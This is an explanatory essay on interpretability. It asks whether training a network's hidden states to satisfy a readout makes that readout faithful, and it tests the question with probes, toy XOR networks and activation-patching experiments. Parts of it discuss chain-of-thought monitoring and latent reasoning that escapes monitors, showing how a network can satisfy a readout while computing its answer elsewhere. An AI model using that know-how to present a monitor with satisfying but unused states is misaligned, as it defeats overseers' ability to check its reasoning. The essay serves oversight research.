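# Does Training Hidden States to Satisfy a Readout Make the Readout a Faithful View of the Computation?

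## What a readout is and what would make it faithful

A neural network turns an input into an output through its hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that nobody designed to be readable. A readout is any function that maps those hidden states to a label, a score or a piece of text meant to describe what the network is computing. Most readouts are small, and researchers usually fit them to a network that has already been trained. Researchers can also train the network itself until the readout gives the desired output. It is an open question whether the network then computes its answer from the information the readout uses, or whether the readout merely becomes correct while the answer comes from somewhere else.

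### Hidden states, layers and positions

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), describes how OpenAI's GPT-2 works. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. A matrix converts each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers (in the largest GPT-2). The vector then passes through 48 layers, each of which adds something to it and outputs a vector of the same size. The transpose of the same matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

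A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one layer and one position in the text. A prompt of 30 tokens gives this GPT-2 a grid of 1,440 hidden states, 30 across and 48 up. Information moves up the grid at each position, and a mechanism called attention moves it sideways, from earlier positions to later ones. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention can read earlier positions only from the layer below, so a result that the network computes at one layer is usable only at a later one. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can run one after another before the model has to produce a token.

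Suppose someone buys four coffees at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. To find the change, most people would work out the total, 12, and subtract it from 20 to get 8. If a transformer does the same in a single pass, it must represent the 12 somewhere in the grid of hidden states, below the layer where it does the subtraction. Nothing marks where the 12 is, and it need not be encoded in any particular form.

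### Reading a network that stays fixed

The standard tool for finding such a value is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as

$$f_k(h_k) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $h_k$ is the hidden state at layer $k$, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each possible label, $b$ is a list of offsets, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. To look for the total in the coffee sum, one would run the network on some thousands of similar sums, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and adjust $W$ and $b$ until the row for the true total tends to get the highest score. Fresh sums then show how well the probe does. The network's own weights stay as they were throughout. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, and they block the training signal from flowing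 back into the model so that the measurement cannot disturb it.

A value that a readout can recover in this way is *decodable*. This is a weaker property than it may sound, because even an untrained network can make a value easier to decode. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small handwritten-digit classifier with random weights, the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after the random layers. They also point out that no layer can contain more information about the label than the input image does. Deeper layers can, however, make that information easier for a linear map to extract. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

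A probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. If a hidden state held only the 4 and the 3, a sufficiently powerful probe could multiply them and return 12. This is one reason researchers tend to prefer linear probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels that they could learn only by memorising. Non-linear probes learned these labels well, which makes their high scores on real labels harder to credit to the model. Belinkov's larger criticism also applies to linear probes. The model and the probe learn in separate steps, and a good probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

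The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a post about GPT-2, is a readout that needs no fitting. It takes the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into token scores and applies it to hidden states from earlier layers. In GPT-2 the result often makes sense. A decent guess at the next token appears somewhere in the middle of the network, and later layers refine it. But the lens can miss information that the network holds. In one passage from the post, GPT-2 correctly predicts that the word "plasma" will recur, so some record of the earlier "plasma" must have survived inside the network, yet the word becomes the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist also notes that a network could perform the same computation with its vectors rotated at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers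 with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens does fail in practice, giving implausible predictions for two other language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

### Reasoning in text and reasoning in hidden states

For a few years, a simpler way to see a model's intermediate steps was to have it write them down. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out its working before the answer, for example "four times three is twelve, twenty minus twelve is eight." Each written token also goes back into the model as input, so a 12 produced at the last layer can be processed by all the layers again. Ashuach and colleagues note that a long enough chain lets a model solve tasks of any depth. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base an argument for oversight on this, since long serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the written chain,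 where a monitor can read it. They call such monitoring imperfect and warn that the opportunity may be fragile.

Writing everything out also takes a lot of computation. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, argue that most tokens in a chain of thought are there for fluency, yet the model uses nearly the same computation on them as on the few that need planning. Their method, Coconut, skips the conversion to words and feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. A hidden state reused this way is called a latent thought. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only around ten of them per problem. Latent thoughts leave no text to inspect. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that these vectors have no inherent textual interpretation,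 and attributes both the gain in efficiency and the safety concern to this.

A different design, the looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reported that OpenAI had used it for part of its Astra model, and cited studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thought the alarm was misdirected, because extra passes add computation in hidden states just as ordinary layers do, and do not by themselves suppress written reasoning. That seems right, but it also implies that ordinary models can carry out some of their steps without writing them down.

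Those unwritten steps are the practical reason to care about readouts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. People who want to check such reasoning, or correct its steps during training, have to use the hidden states.

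### Changing the network until the readout is satisfied

A probe on a finished network may simply fail to find the intermediate steps. One response is to train the network so that a probe will find them. Ashuach and colleagues do this with a linear head they call a step predictor, and their training objective is a clean example of a *readout loss*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{CE}(W h_{t_i}, v_i)$$

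The first term penalises wrong answers, as in ordinary training. In the second, $k$ is the number of intermediate steps, $v_i$ is the correct result of step $i$, $h_{t_i}$ is the last-layer hidden state at the position assigned to that step, and $W$ is the readout. CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the readout puts less probability on the correct result. The weight $\lambda$, which Ashuach and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the steps count relative to the answer. For the coffee sum, $k$ would be 2, with $v_1 = 12$ and $v_2 = 8$. The readout feeds nothing back into the model, and they remove it after training.

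Training hidden states to satisfy a readout differs from fitting a probe in which parameters the training can change. Both procedures use a linear map from hidden states to labels, both minimise cross-entropy, and both may end with a readout that is right nearly every time. When Alain and Bengio fit a probe, they update only $W$ and $b$, and a single instruction in the code stops the gradient from passing into the model. Without that instruction, the gradient continues through $h$ into the network's own weights, and training changes the network until its hidden states suit the readout.

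Training with a readout loss changes what a high score means. If a probe on a fixed network recovers 12, the network learned to encode 12, or something from which a linear map can get 12, independently of the probe. When a readout recovers 12 after training with a readout loss, the optimiser has reduced the second term of the formula, as it was set up to do. The score is still informative, since the training could have failed, but it is no longer independent evidence of how the network would have computed the sum without that loss.

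Training can also push a network towards a chosen internal structure without a readout loss. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains the network on interventions. It swaps hidden states between runs and penalises the network when its answer differs from the one a stated causal model predicts.

### Three claims inside "faithful"

People call a readout faithful when it shows what the network is really doing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to separate faithfulness more clearly from the other things one might want of an interpretation. For readouts it helps to go further and divide faithfulness itself, because the word covers three claims:

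1. The readout gives the right value.
2. The network computes that value and uses it somewhere on the way to its answer.
3. The very states that the readout reads lie on the path to the answer.

Checking whether the readout gives the right value is mostly counting, but "right" normally means right for the problem, which may differ from the value the network used. Suppose the network mistakenly uses a total of 13 and answers 7. A readout of 12 then gives the correct total for the coffee problem but misreports the one the network used. This case is worth looking for because the labels in a readout loss come from correct solutions.

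Now suppose the network never uses the total. It could subtract £3 from £20 four times, passing through 17, 14 and 11 to reach 8, while another part of it multiplies four by three and sends the 12 only to the readout. The readout would show the correct total for every sum of this kind, even though the answer would not depend on it. The opposite mismatch also occurs, as when GPT-2 evidently retained and used "plasma" while the logit lens showed other words.

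The claim about location is the most demanding. The network might compute 12, hold it in a middle layer at the word "each", and subtract it from 20 in a later layer, while the readout uses a copy of the 12 at another position. Replacing the copy with 15 would leave the answer at 8, whereas replacing the working value with 15 would change the answer to 5. Researchers make such replacements with activation patching, which inserts a hidden state from one run into another. Sometimes the architecture rules out a location without an experiment. A last-layer state at an earlier position in the prompt has no layer above it, so within a single pass it cannot affect an answer produced at a later position.

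Even if a state lies on the path, overwriting all of it could spoil the answer for reasons unrelated to the total, because a vector of 1,600 numbers has room for the total, the price and the £20 note at once. If the network subtracts the readout's 12, then replacing that 12 with 15, the total of a five-coffee order, should produce 5. Any other wrong answer would not be evidence that the network subtracts the number in the readout.

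How much of this is necessary depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether the network worked out the total could use a readout that looks at a copy, provided the copy and the value the network uses always agree. But they may agree on every familiar sum and differ on an unfamiliar one, which is where a monitor would be most useful. Someone who wants to correct the network's reasoning by editing the state that the readout displays needs the network to be using that state.

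Each of the three can be partial. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic, and they call for a graded one. A network might subtract the total on most sums and use repeated subtraction when the numbers are small, or it might use both methods at once, with each contributing to the final score for 8.

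## Why a network can satisfy a readout without using it

A network can bring a readout loss down to its minimum whichever way it gets its answer. With the sum over steps left out, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(f(h)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{readout}}(Wh)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is the readout, and $f$ stands for everything the network does between $h$ and the answer. The second term constrains $h$ only through the product $Wh$, and $f$ does not appear in it. Nothing in the formula requires $f$ to depend on $Wh$.

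### The objective and its free directions

The size of $W$ determines how much of $h$ this leaves free. In one of their tasks, Ashuach and colleagues use a readout with 100 rows, one for each possible label. With a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, as in the largest GPT-2, a matrix of that size leaves at least 1,500 directions in which $h$ can change without changing any of the readout's scores. The function $f$ can rely entirely on those directions. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't prevent this, because it only increases the penalty for errors in $Wh$, and a network that makes no such errors has zero penalty at any $\lambda$.

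Current work on latent reasoning uses objectives of the same form. LOTUS-aux, a method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), adds $\lambda$ times a step loss to the answer loss. A second network, the auxiliary decoder, is used only during training and computes the step loss by scoring the written reasoning steps given the latent ones. The decoder is a more complicated function of $h$ than $Wh$, but the argument still applies as long as the answer does not pass through the decoder.

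There is a general recipe for a network that exploits this freedom. Take any network that solves the task, with hidden state $u$ and output function $f_0$. Add some new dimensions to the hidden state and a branch that computes the label $v$ from the input and writes it there. Then set every weight that leads from the new dimensions towards the answer to zero:

$$h = (u, v), \qquad Wh = v, \qquad f(h) = f_0(u)$$

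The answers are unchanged, so the answer loss is still zero, and the readout loss is now zero too (or, with cross-entropy, approaches zero as the readout's scores grow). The recipe needs only room for the extra branch.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network that adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output weights on them are 0, 1 and 0. A probe recovers $i+j$ perfectly, although the output comes entirely from the unit that holds the full sum. They meant this as a warning about probes on trained networks, but it applies equally to readout losses, because a readout loss for $i+j$ would already be at its minimum in this network.

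### Three networks with the same loss

A slightly richer example distinguishes the three claims that "faithful" combines. The inputs are three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The intermediate value $v = a \text{ XOR } b$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ. The answer $y = v \text{ XOR } c$ is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. The readout must return $v$.

Ordinary ReLU units, which output $[z]_+ = \max(0, z)$, can compute both values:

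$$v = [a+b]_+ - 2[a+b-1]_+$$

$$y = [s]_+ - 2[s-1]_+ + 2[s-2]_+, \qquad s = a+b+c$$

Network A computes $v$ with the first formula, and its next layer applies the same formula to $v$ and $c$ to get the answer. The readout reads the two units that hold $v$.

Network B also computes $v$ for the readout, but no other part of the network uses it. The answer comes from the second formula, which counts the ones among the inputs and never forms $a \text{ XOR } b$.

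Network C computes $v$ twice, in two separate pairs of units. The readout reads one pair, and the next layer combines the other pair with $c$.

All three networks return the right $v$ and the right $y$ on all eight possible inputs, so all three have zero loss. They differ when the read state is replaced with the one from another input, a small interchange intervention. If the answer depends on the $v$ in that state, it should become $v' \text{ XOR } c$, where $v'$ comes from the second input and $c$ from the first. Suppose the first input is 1, 0, 1, so that $v = 1$ and $y = 0$, and the second is 1, 1, 0, so that $v' = 0$. After the swap, the answer should be $0 \text{ XOR } 1 = 1$. Network A returns 1, but networks B and C still return 0.

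Eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs, counting each input paired with itself.

| Network | Where the answer comes from | Readout gives the right value | Network computes $v$ and uses it | Read state lies on the path | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the read $v$, and $c$ | yes | yes | yes | 64 of 64 |
| B | a count of the ones in $a$, $b$, $c$ | yes | no | no | 32 of 64 |
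| C | an unread copy of $v$, and $c$ | yes | yes | no | 32 of 64 |

B and C succeed only on the 32 pairs in which both inputs have the same $v$, where the swap shouldn't change the answer anyway. On the other 32 pairs, A always gives the expected answer and B and C never do. The swap also can't distinguish B from C. Distinguishing them would require finding C's unread copy and swapping it, which would give the expected answer on all 64 pairs.

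Here the formulas define the wiring, so it is clear what each network uses. A trained network may have no single right description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and searched exhaustively for explanations of it. Several sub-networks each reproduced XOR without error. Both candidate algorithms they tried passed the swap test perfectly, each at several places in the network. A perfect swap score is therefore good evidence that a state behaves like $v$, but it doesn't exclude other accounts of the same network.

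### What pushes training towards use

A, B and C have the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture, its size and how gradient descent behaves.

The surest way to get A is to remove every other path to the answer. If the final layer of the XOR network receives only the read state and $c$, the answer has to depend on the read state, because $c$ alone predicts $y$ no better than chance. But the final layer may still use the state in an unintended way. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study networks that first predict a set of concepts and then compute the label from those alone. They find that training labels for every concept provably fix the concepts, but do not guarantee that the next layer uses them as intended. If two concepts are strongly correlated in the training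 data, that layer can use either one.

In their experiment, a network of this kind had to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd. The training data left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. When trained with labels for all the digits, the network had an F1 score (1 when every prediction is right) of 0.97 on the kinds of pair it had trained on and 0.40 on the missing kind. The score on the missing kind rose to 0.97 only when they also trained the final layer directly on true digits and their correct answers.

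Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, every network that fits the training labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rule if no unintended combination of concepts and final layer fits those labels. That condition is hard to meet without concept labels. With digits restricted to 0 to 4, the odd-or-even task has about 100,000 unintended solutions, compared with 64 when the designer fixes the rule in advance. The theorem also assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, which excludes networks B and C.

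Limited capacity is a weaker reason to expect a network to use the readout. The answer and the readout are two tasks that share a hidden state, so results on multi-task learning apply. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) analyses $k$ linear regression tasks that share a module with $r$ outputs. If $r$ is at least $k$, there is an optimum at which every task has the same solution it would have had alone. Two dimensions are therefore enough to separate one numerical answer from one numerical readout, and language models have thousands. Making the shared module too small can cause the tasks to interfere with each other.

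*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) gives a related bound on the predictive information a shared latent state can provide across all tasks, which is at most the state's capacity plus the redundancy among the task labels. The XOR labels have no redundancy when all eight inputs are equally likely, because knowing $v$ gives no information about $y$, even though $v$ is useful for computing it. Using $v$ could therefore save only computation, and here it saves none. Network A needs five ReLU units if one of them carries $c$ to the second layer. Network B also needs five, with one layer fewer, and Network C needs seven. A shortage of units would disfavour C, but it wouldn't favour A over B.

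Training can also favour computation that serves both losses. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, consider networks with one hidden layer that learn a main task and an auxiliary task together. Keeping the weights small, as the common technique of weight decay does, amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{h} \sqrt{(m_h^{\text{aux}})^2 + (m_h^{\text{main}})^2}$$

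where $h$ now numbers the hidden units and $m_h$ measures how strongly each task uses unit $h$. If both tasks need the same feature at strength 1, one shared unit costs $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate units cost 2. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) likewise shows that weight decay encourages outputs to share neurons. According to *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024), joint training can lead to very different solutions from separate training even when the tasks are unrelated.

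These results give only limited support for expecting network A. In Lippl and Lindsey's analysis, joint training assigns separate units to features that are correlated but not identical. Network B has such features, since its units for $v$ add $a$ and $b$, while its units for the answer add $a$, $b$ and $c$. Training on the auxiliary task first and then on the main task can adapt a correlated feature, so it may matter whether the readout loss is applied before the answer loss or alongside it. The theory covers only shallow networks. In experiments on deeper ones, joint training helped a convolutional image classifier learn from fewer examples but gave a vision transformer no similar benefit.

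Ease of learning is probably the strongest of these pressures when the computation is long. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that, with labels for the intermediate results, a simple model can learn a larger version of the XOR problem, the parity of an unknown subset of $d$ bits, in a number of gradient updates that is polynomial in $d$. Without those labels, the error almost always stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$. Training would therefore be very unlikely to find a large version of network B, because its answer branch gets no help from the intermediate labels.

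The proof concerns a model that writes its intermediate results into a sequence, where later steps can build on them. A readout feeds nothing back to the network, which still has to learn to carry $v$ to the answer. The argument also doesn't rule out C, which computes $v$ and uses it, but from a different place. In the three-bit and coffee-order examples, B is easy to learn anyway.

Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to identify the logical relation between two sentences. Test accuracy was 88.5% when the training data included labelled pairs of phrases from the sentences and 54.5% when it did not. Swapping hidden states showed that the more accurate model only partly followed the phrase-by-phrase computation.

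### Last-layer states and latent thoughts

In a transformer, the choice of which state to read can decide whether the third claim holds before training begins. Later positions cannot read a last-layer state, a limit that *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) set out to remove. The model uses such a state only to predict the next token, and inside a prompt it discards that prediction. The gradient of the answer loss with respect to a last-layer state inside the prompt is therefore exactly zero, whatever the weights.

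A readout on the last layer at an earlier prompt position can therefore be no better than network C. At best, later positions take the same value from a lower layer. Ashuach and colleagues place their readout on such states.

The two losses can still affect the same lower layers. The gradient of the readout loss passes through the lower layers at its position, and later positions can attend to most of those layers. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a position can come to hold something useful to later ones. It may leave "breadcrumbs", which are features computed for its own prediction that also happen to be useful at later positions. Or it may "pre-cache", which means that the loss at later positions has trained it to compute features irrelevant to its own prediction.

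One way to measure pre-caching is to block the gradient from later losses to earlier hidden states during training. In one setting of an artificial task that rewards preparing values in advance, a normally trained model reached a loss of 0.016, compared with 0.97 for a model trained with blocked gradients and 1.26 for always answering zero. Small language models such as GPT-2 seemed to rely mostly on breadcrumbs, though pre-caching was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

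A readout loss trains the earlier position to compute $v$ whether or not the answer needs it, and later positions may or may not use it. Ashuach and colleagues found both outcomes in two tasks where their readout was accurate. The model used the positions they read from in one task but not the other.

Hao and colleagues' Coconut removes the dead end by feeding the last-layer state back into the network, so every layer at the next position can process it. *CoLT* (2026) does the same in models that handle images and text, and the final answer can attend to all the latent thoughts before it. Fan and colleagues' own solution was to give later positions a weighted sum of the states from all layers. This raised accuracy from 68% to 100% on a task that required tracking a random walk across a grid, which suggests that the standard design loses something useful.

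A latent thought can affect the answer but doesn't have to. If the answer can also attend to the original question, network B remains possible: its latent thoughts decode correctly, but its answer comes straight from the prompt. The free directions also remain, because Coconut feeds back the whole vector and a readout may depend on only a small part of it. A latent thought could hold $v$ twice, once in the directions that $W$ reads and once in others, with only the second copy affecting the answer. In the XOR example, replacing the whole vector would then give the expected answer in 64 of 64 cases, and replacing only the part that $W$ reads would give it in 32.

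## How to test whether a model uses what a readout reads

In the XOR example, only swapping hidden states distinguished network A from networks B and C. Researchers have several tests for trained models. The weaker ones check that a state contains a value, while the stronger ones check that changing the value changes the answer as it should. All of them can mislead, some by overstating what the model uses and others by understating it.

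### Probe accuracy and control tasks

Scoring a probe on fresh examples is the easiest test, but part of the score may be the probe's own work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimated that part with the randomised labels mentioned earlier. They fitted probes to name each word's part of speech, out of 45 options, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and fitted the probes again. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

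$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence about ELMo.

A control task tests only for the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

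*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's states encode the property. That is reasonable, but it adds little for a model trained with a readout loss, because the training was meant to put the value in the states. Networks A, B and C would all pass a selectivity test.

### Removing the value

If a model needs a value, erasing it should make its predictions worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used from the hidden states, and fitted a new probe to what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the deletions, it was right about 94% of the time.

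| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
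| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT did no worse after phrase-boundary information was removed, even though that information was easy to decode. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training, the removal lowered accuracy by about a point. Coarse part of speech looks useful to BERT, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The 87-point drop in word accuracy after removing dependency information is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points.

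Many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this doesn't remove the value from the state. Suppose a state holds the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. In every case that Jiang checked in small trained networks, a new probe matched the original probe's accuracy, even after all the directions that the original used were deleted. In one task, which involved tracking nested brackets, the deletion still lowered the model's accuracy by close to a third. So the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs the value.

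When Jiang continued deleting until no linear probe beat chance, one pretrained model lost 71% of its accuracy and another lost 89%. Random deletions of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Some of these states had looked irrelevant when the deletions stopped sooner.

One way to test a model trained with a readout loss is to delete the directions that $W$ reads, but the network may well hold a second copy of the value in directions that $W$ does not read. Fitting a new probe after the deletion is an easy way to check for a second copy, although a linear probe will miss one that the network encodes non-linearly.

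### Zeros, noise and backup routes

A cruder test overwrites a whole state with zeros or noise. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent thought at a time to zero and recorded the share of answers that changed, called the flip rate. Several models had flip rates of 10% to 20% or more on maths word problems, while rates on commonsense questions were mostly below 10%.

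A flip shows that the state can affect the answer, but not what the state contributes. Later layers may never have received a vector of zeros during training and may fail for that reason alone. Large noise has the same problem, and the random cuts to BERT show how severe it can be. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of how language models represent moral content, also warns that such results depend on the size of the intervention. The results are easier to interpret if experimenters vary the size and compare each change with a random one of equal size.

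The opposite error occurs when the network compensates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on language models, in which disabling one component activated later components that are normally dormant. In the coffee sum, a network that normally subtracts the total, 12, from 20 might subtract 3 four times if the 12 were removed. The answer would still be 8, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network never used the total. Swaps can also trigger such backups, and detecting a backup usually requires disabling several components at once.

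### Swapping in a state from another run

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one the network produced on another input, rather than with a blank or noisy one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count from the state of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that state no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count much less well, yet swaps changed the answer. When they copied the state of a shape that appeared in both images from a two-shape run into a one-shape run, the model answered 2.

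*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) lists similar mismatches in language models. For example, steering for user attributes works only at layers after the one where a probe is most accurate. Choosing a layer by its probe accuracy can therefore lead to testing the wrong layer.

The outcome also depends on which output the experimenter measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped whole hidden states in the middle of a written chain of thought, just before the model named one of several candidate answers. The swap strongly controlled which candidate the model named next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper points out that the swap is almost guaranteed to control the next word, because the state just before a word has to carry whatever later layers need to produce it.

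A swap may also move the answer toward the right value without reaching it. In one of Huang and Chang's three-shape images, copying a state from the full image moved the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Whether that counts as success depends on what the experimenter predicted beforehand.

### Predicting the answer after a swap

An interchange intervention settles the prediction in advance. The experimenter writes down a causal model, such as "multiply to get the total, then subtract it from the payment", and matches one of its variables to a hidden state. In the earlier coffee swap, the four-coffee order is the *base* input, the five-coffee order is the *source*, and the predicted answer is 5. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* defines the interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs on which the two agree:

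$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,C_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base input, and $s$ is the source input. $C$ is the causal model with variable $V$, and $N$ is the network with the matching hidden state $H$. The arrow means "set to the value it has on the source". The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Real tasks have too many base-source pairs to test them all, so researchers test a sample.

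The paper gives an example in which perfect behaviour hides an imperfect match. A small network has to return "true" when its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and it returns "true" if they add up to more than 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. The proposed causal model matches $h_1$ to $x_1$ and $h_2$ to $x_2$. Take the base (0, 1) and replace $h_1$ with its value from the source (1, 0). Both variables should now be true, but the units add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network returns "false". It had been relying on the small amount that each unit carries about the other input. Over both units there are 32 ordered pairs, and the network agrees with the causal model on 26, an accuracy of 81.25%.

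A network that ignored the swaps altogether would score 75%, because only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the answer. On those 8, the real network is right 4 times. XOR networks B and C also scored 50% without using the read state. Interchange accuracy is hard to interpret without the score a network would get if it didn't use the state, and it is clearer to report a separate score for the swaps that should change the answer.

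A swap can also produce a combination of states that no input would. In the example above, no input gives 0.45 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second. The test partly depends on such combinations, because it has to separate values that normally go together, but they make it less certain that the network is working as it usually does.

### Swapping only part of a state

Since a readout may use only a few directions in a state, testing it properly means swapping those directions and leaving the rest alone. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

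$$h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce the right answer through a path that the network doesn't normally use. In their toy network, an input $x$ produces three hidden units, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit holds $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second feeds into the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

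Suppose we now patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would if $v$ carried $x$ to the output. The patch works for every pair of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. But it works by taking the difference between the runs in the useless first unit and adding half of it to the dormant second unit.

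Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, using the other person's name. The direction appeared to control which name GPT-2 chose, even though earlier analysis had found that the feed-forward block containing it contributed almost nothing.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They also object to the proposed check, which repeats the patch using only the part of $v$ that the next weights can read. The check would reject the third unit of the toy network, which everyone accepts as genuine, because the patch then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They count the disputed GPT-2 directions as a failure to find any structure,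 because the directions had interchange accuracies of 0% to 4.2% on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time.

The reply is right about GPT-2, where a strict interchange test would have ruled out the finding anyway. In the toy network, however, that test gives a perfect score even though the second unit plays no part in any ordinary run. The unit's lack of a role matters more than the score when judging whether a readout shows the computation the network normally performs. Replacing the first two units outright, instead of patching one direction through them, reveals the problem, because the state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

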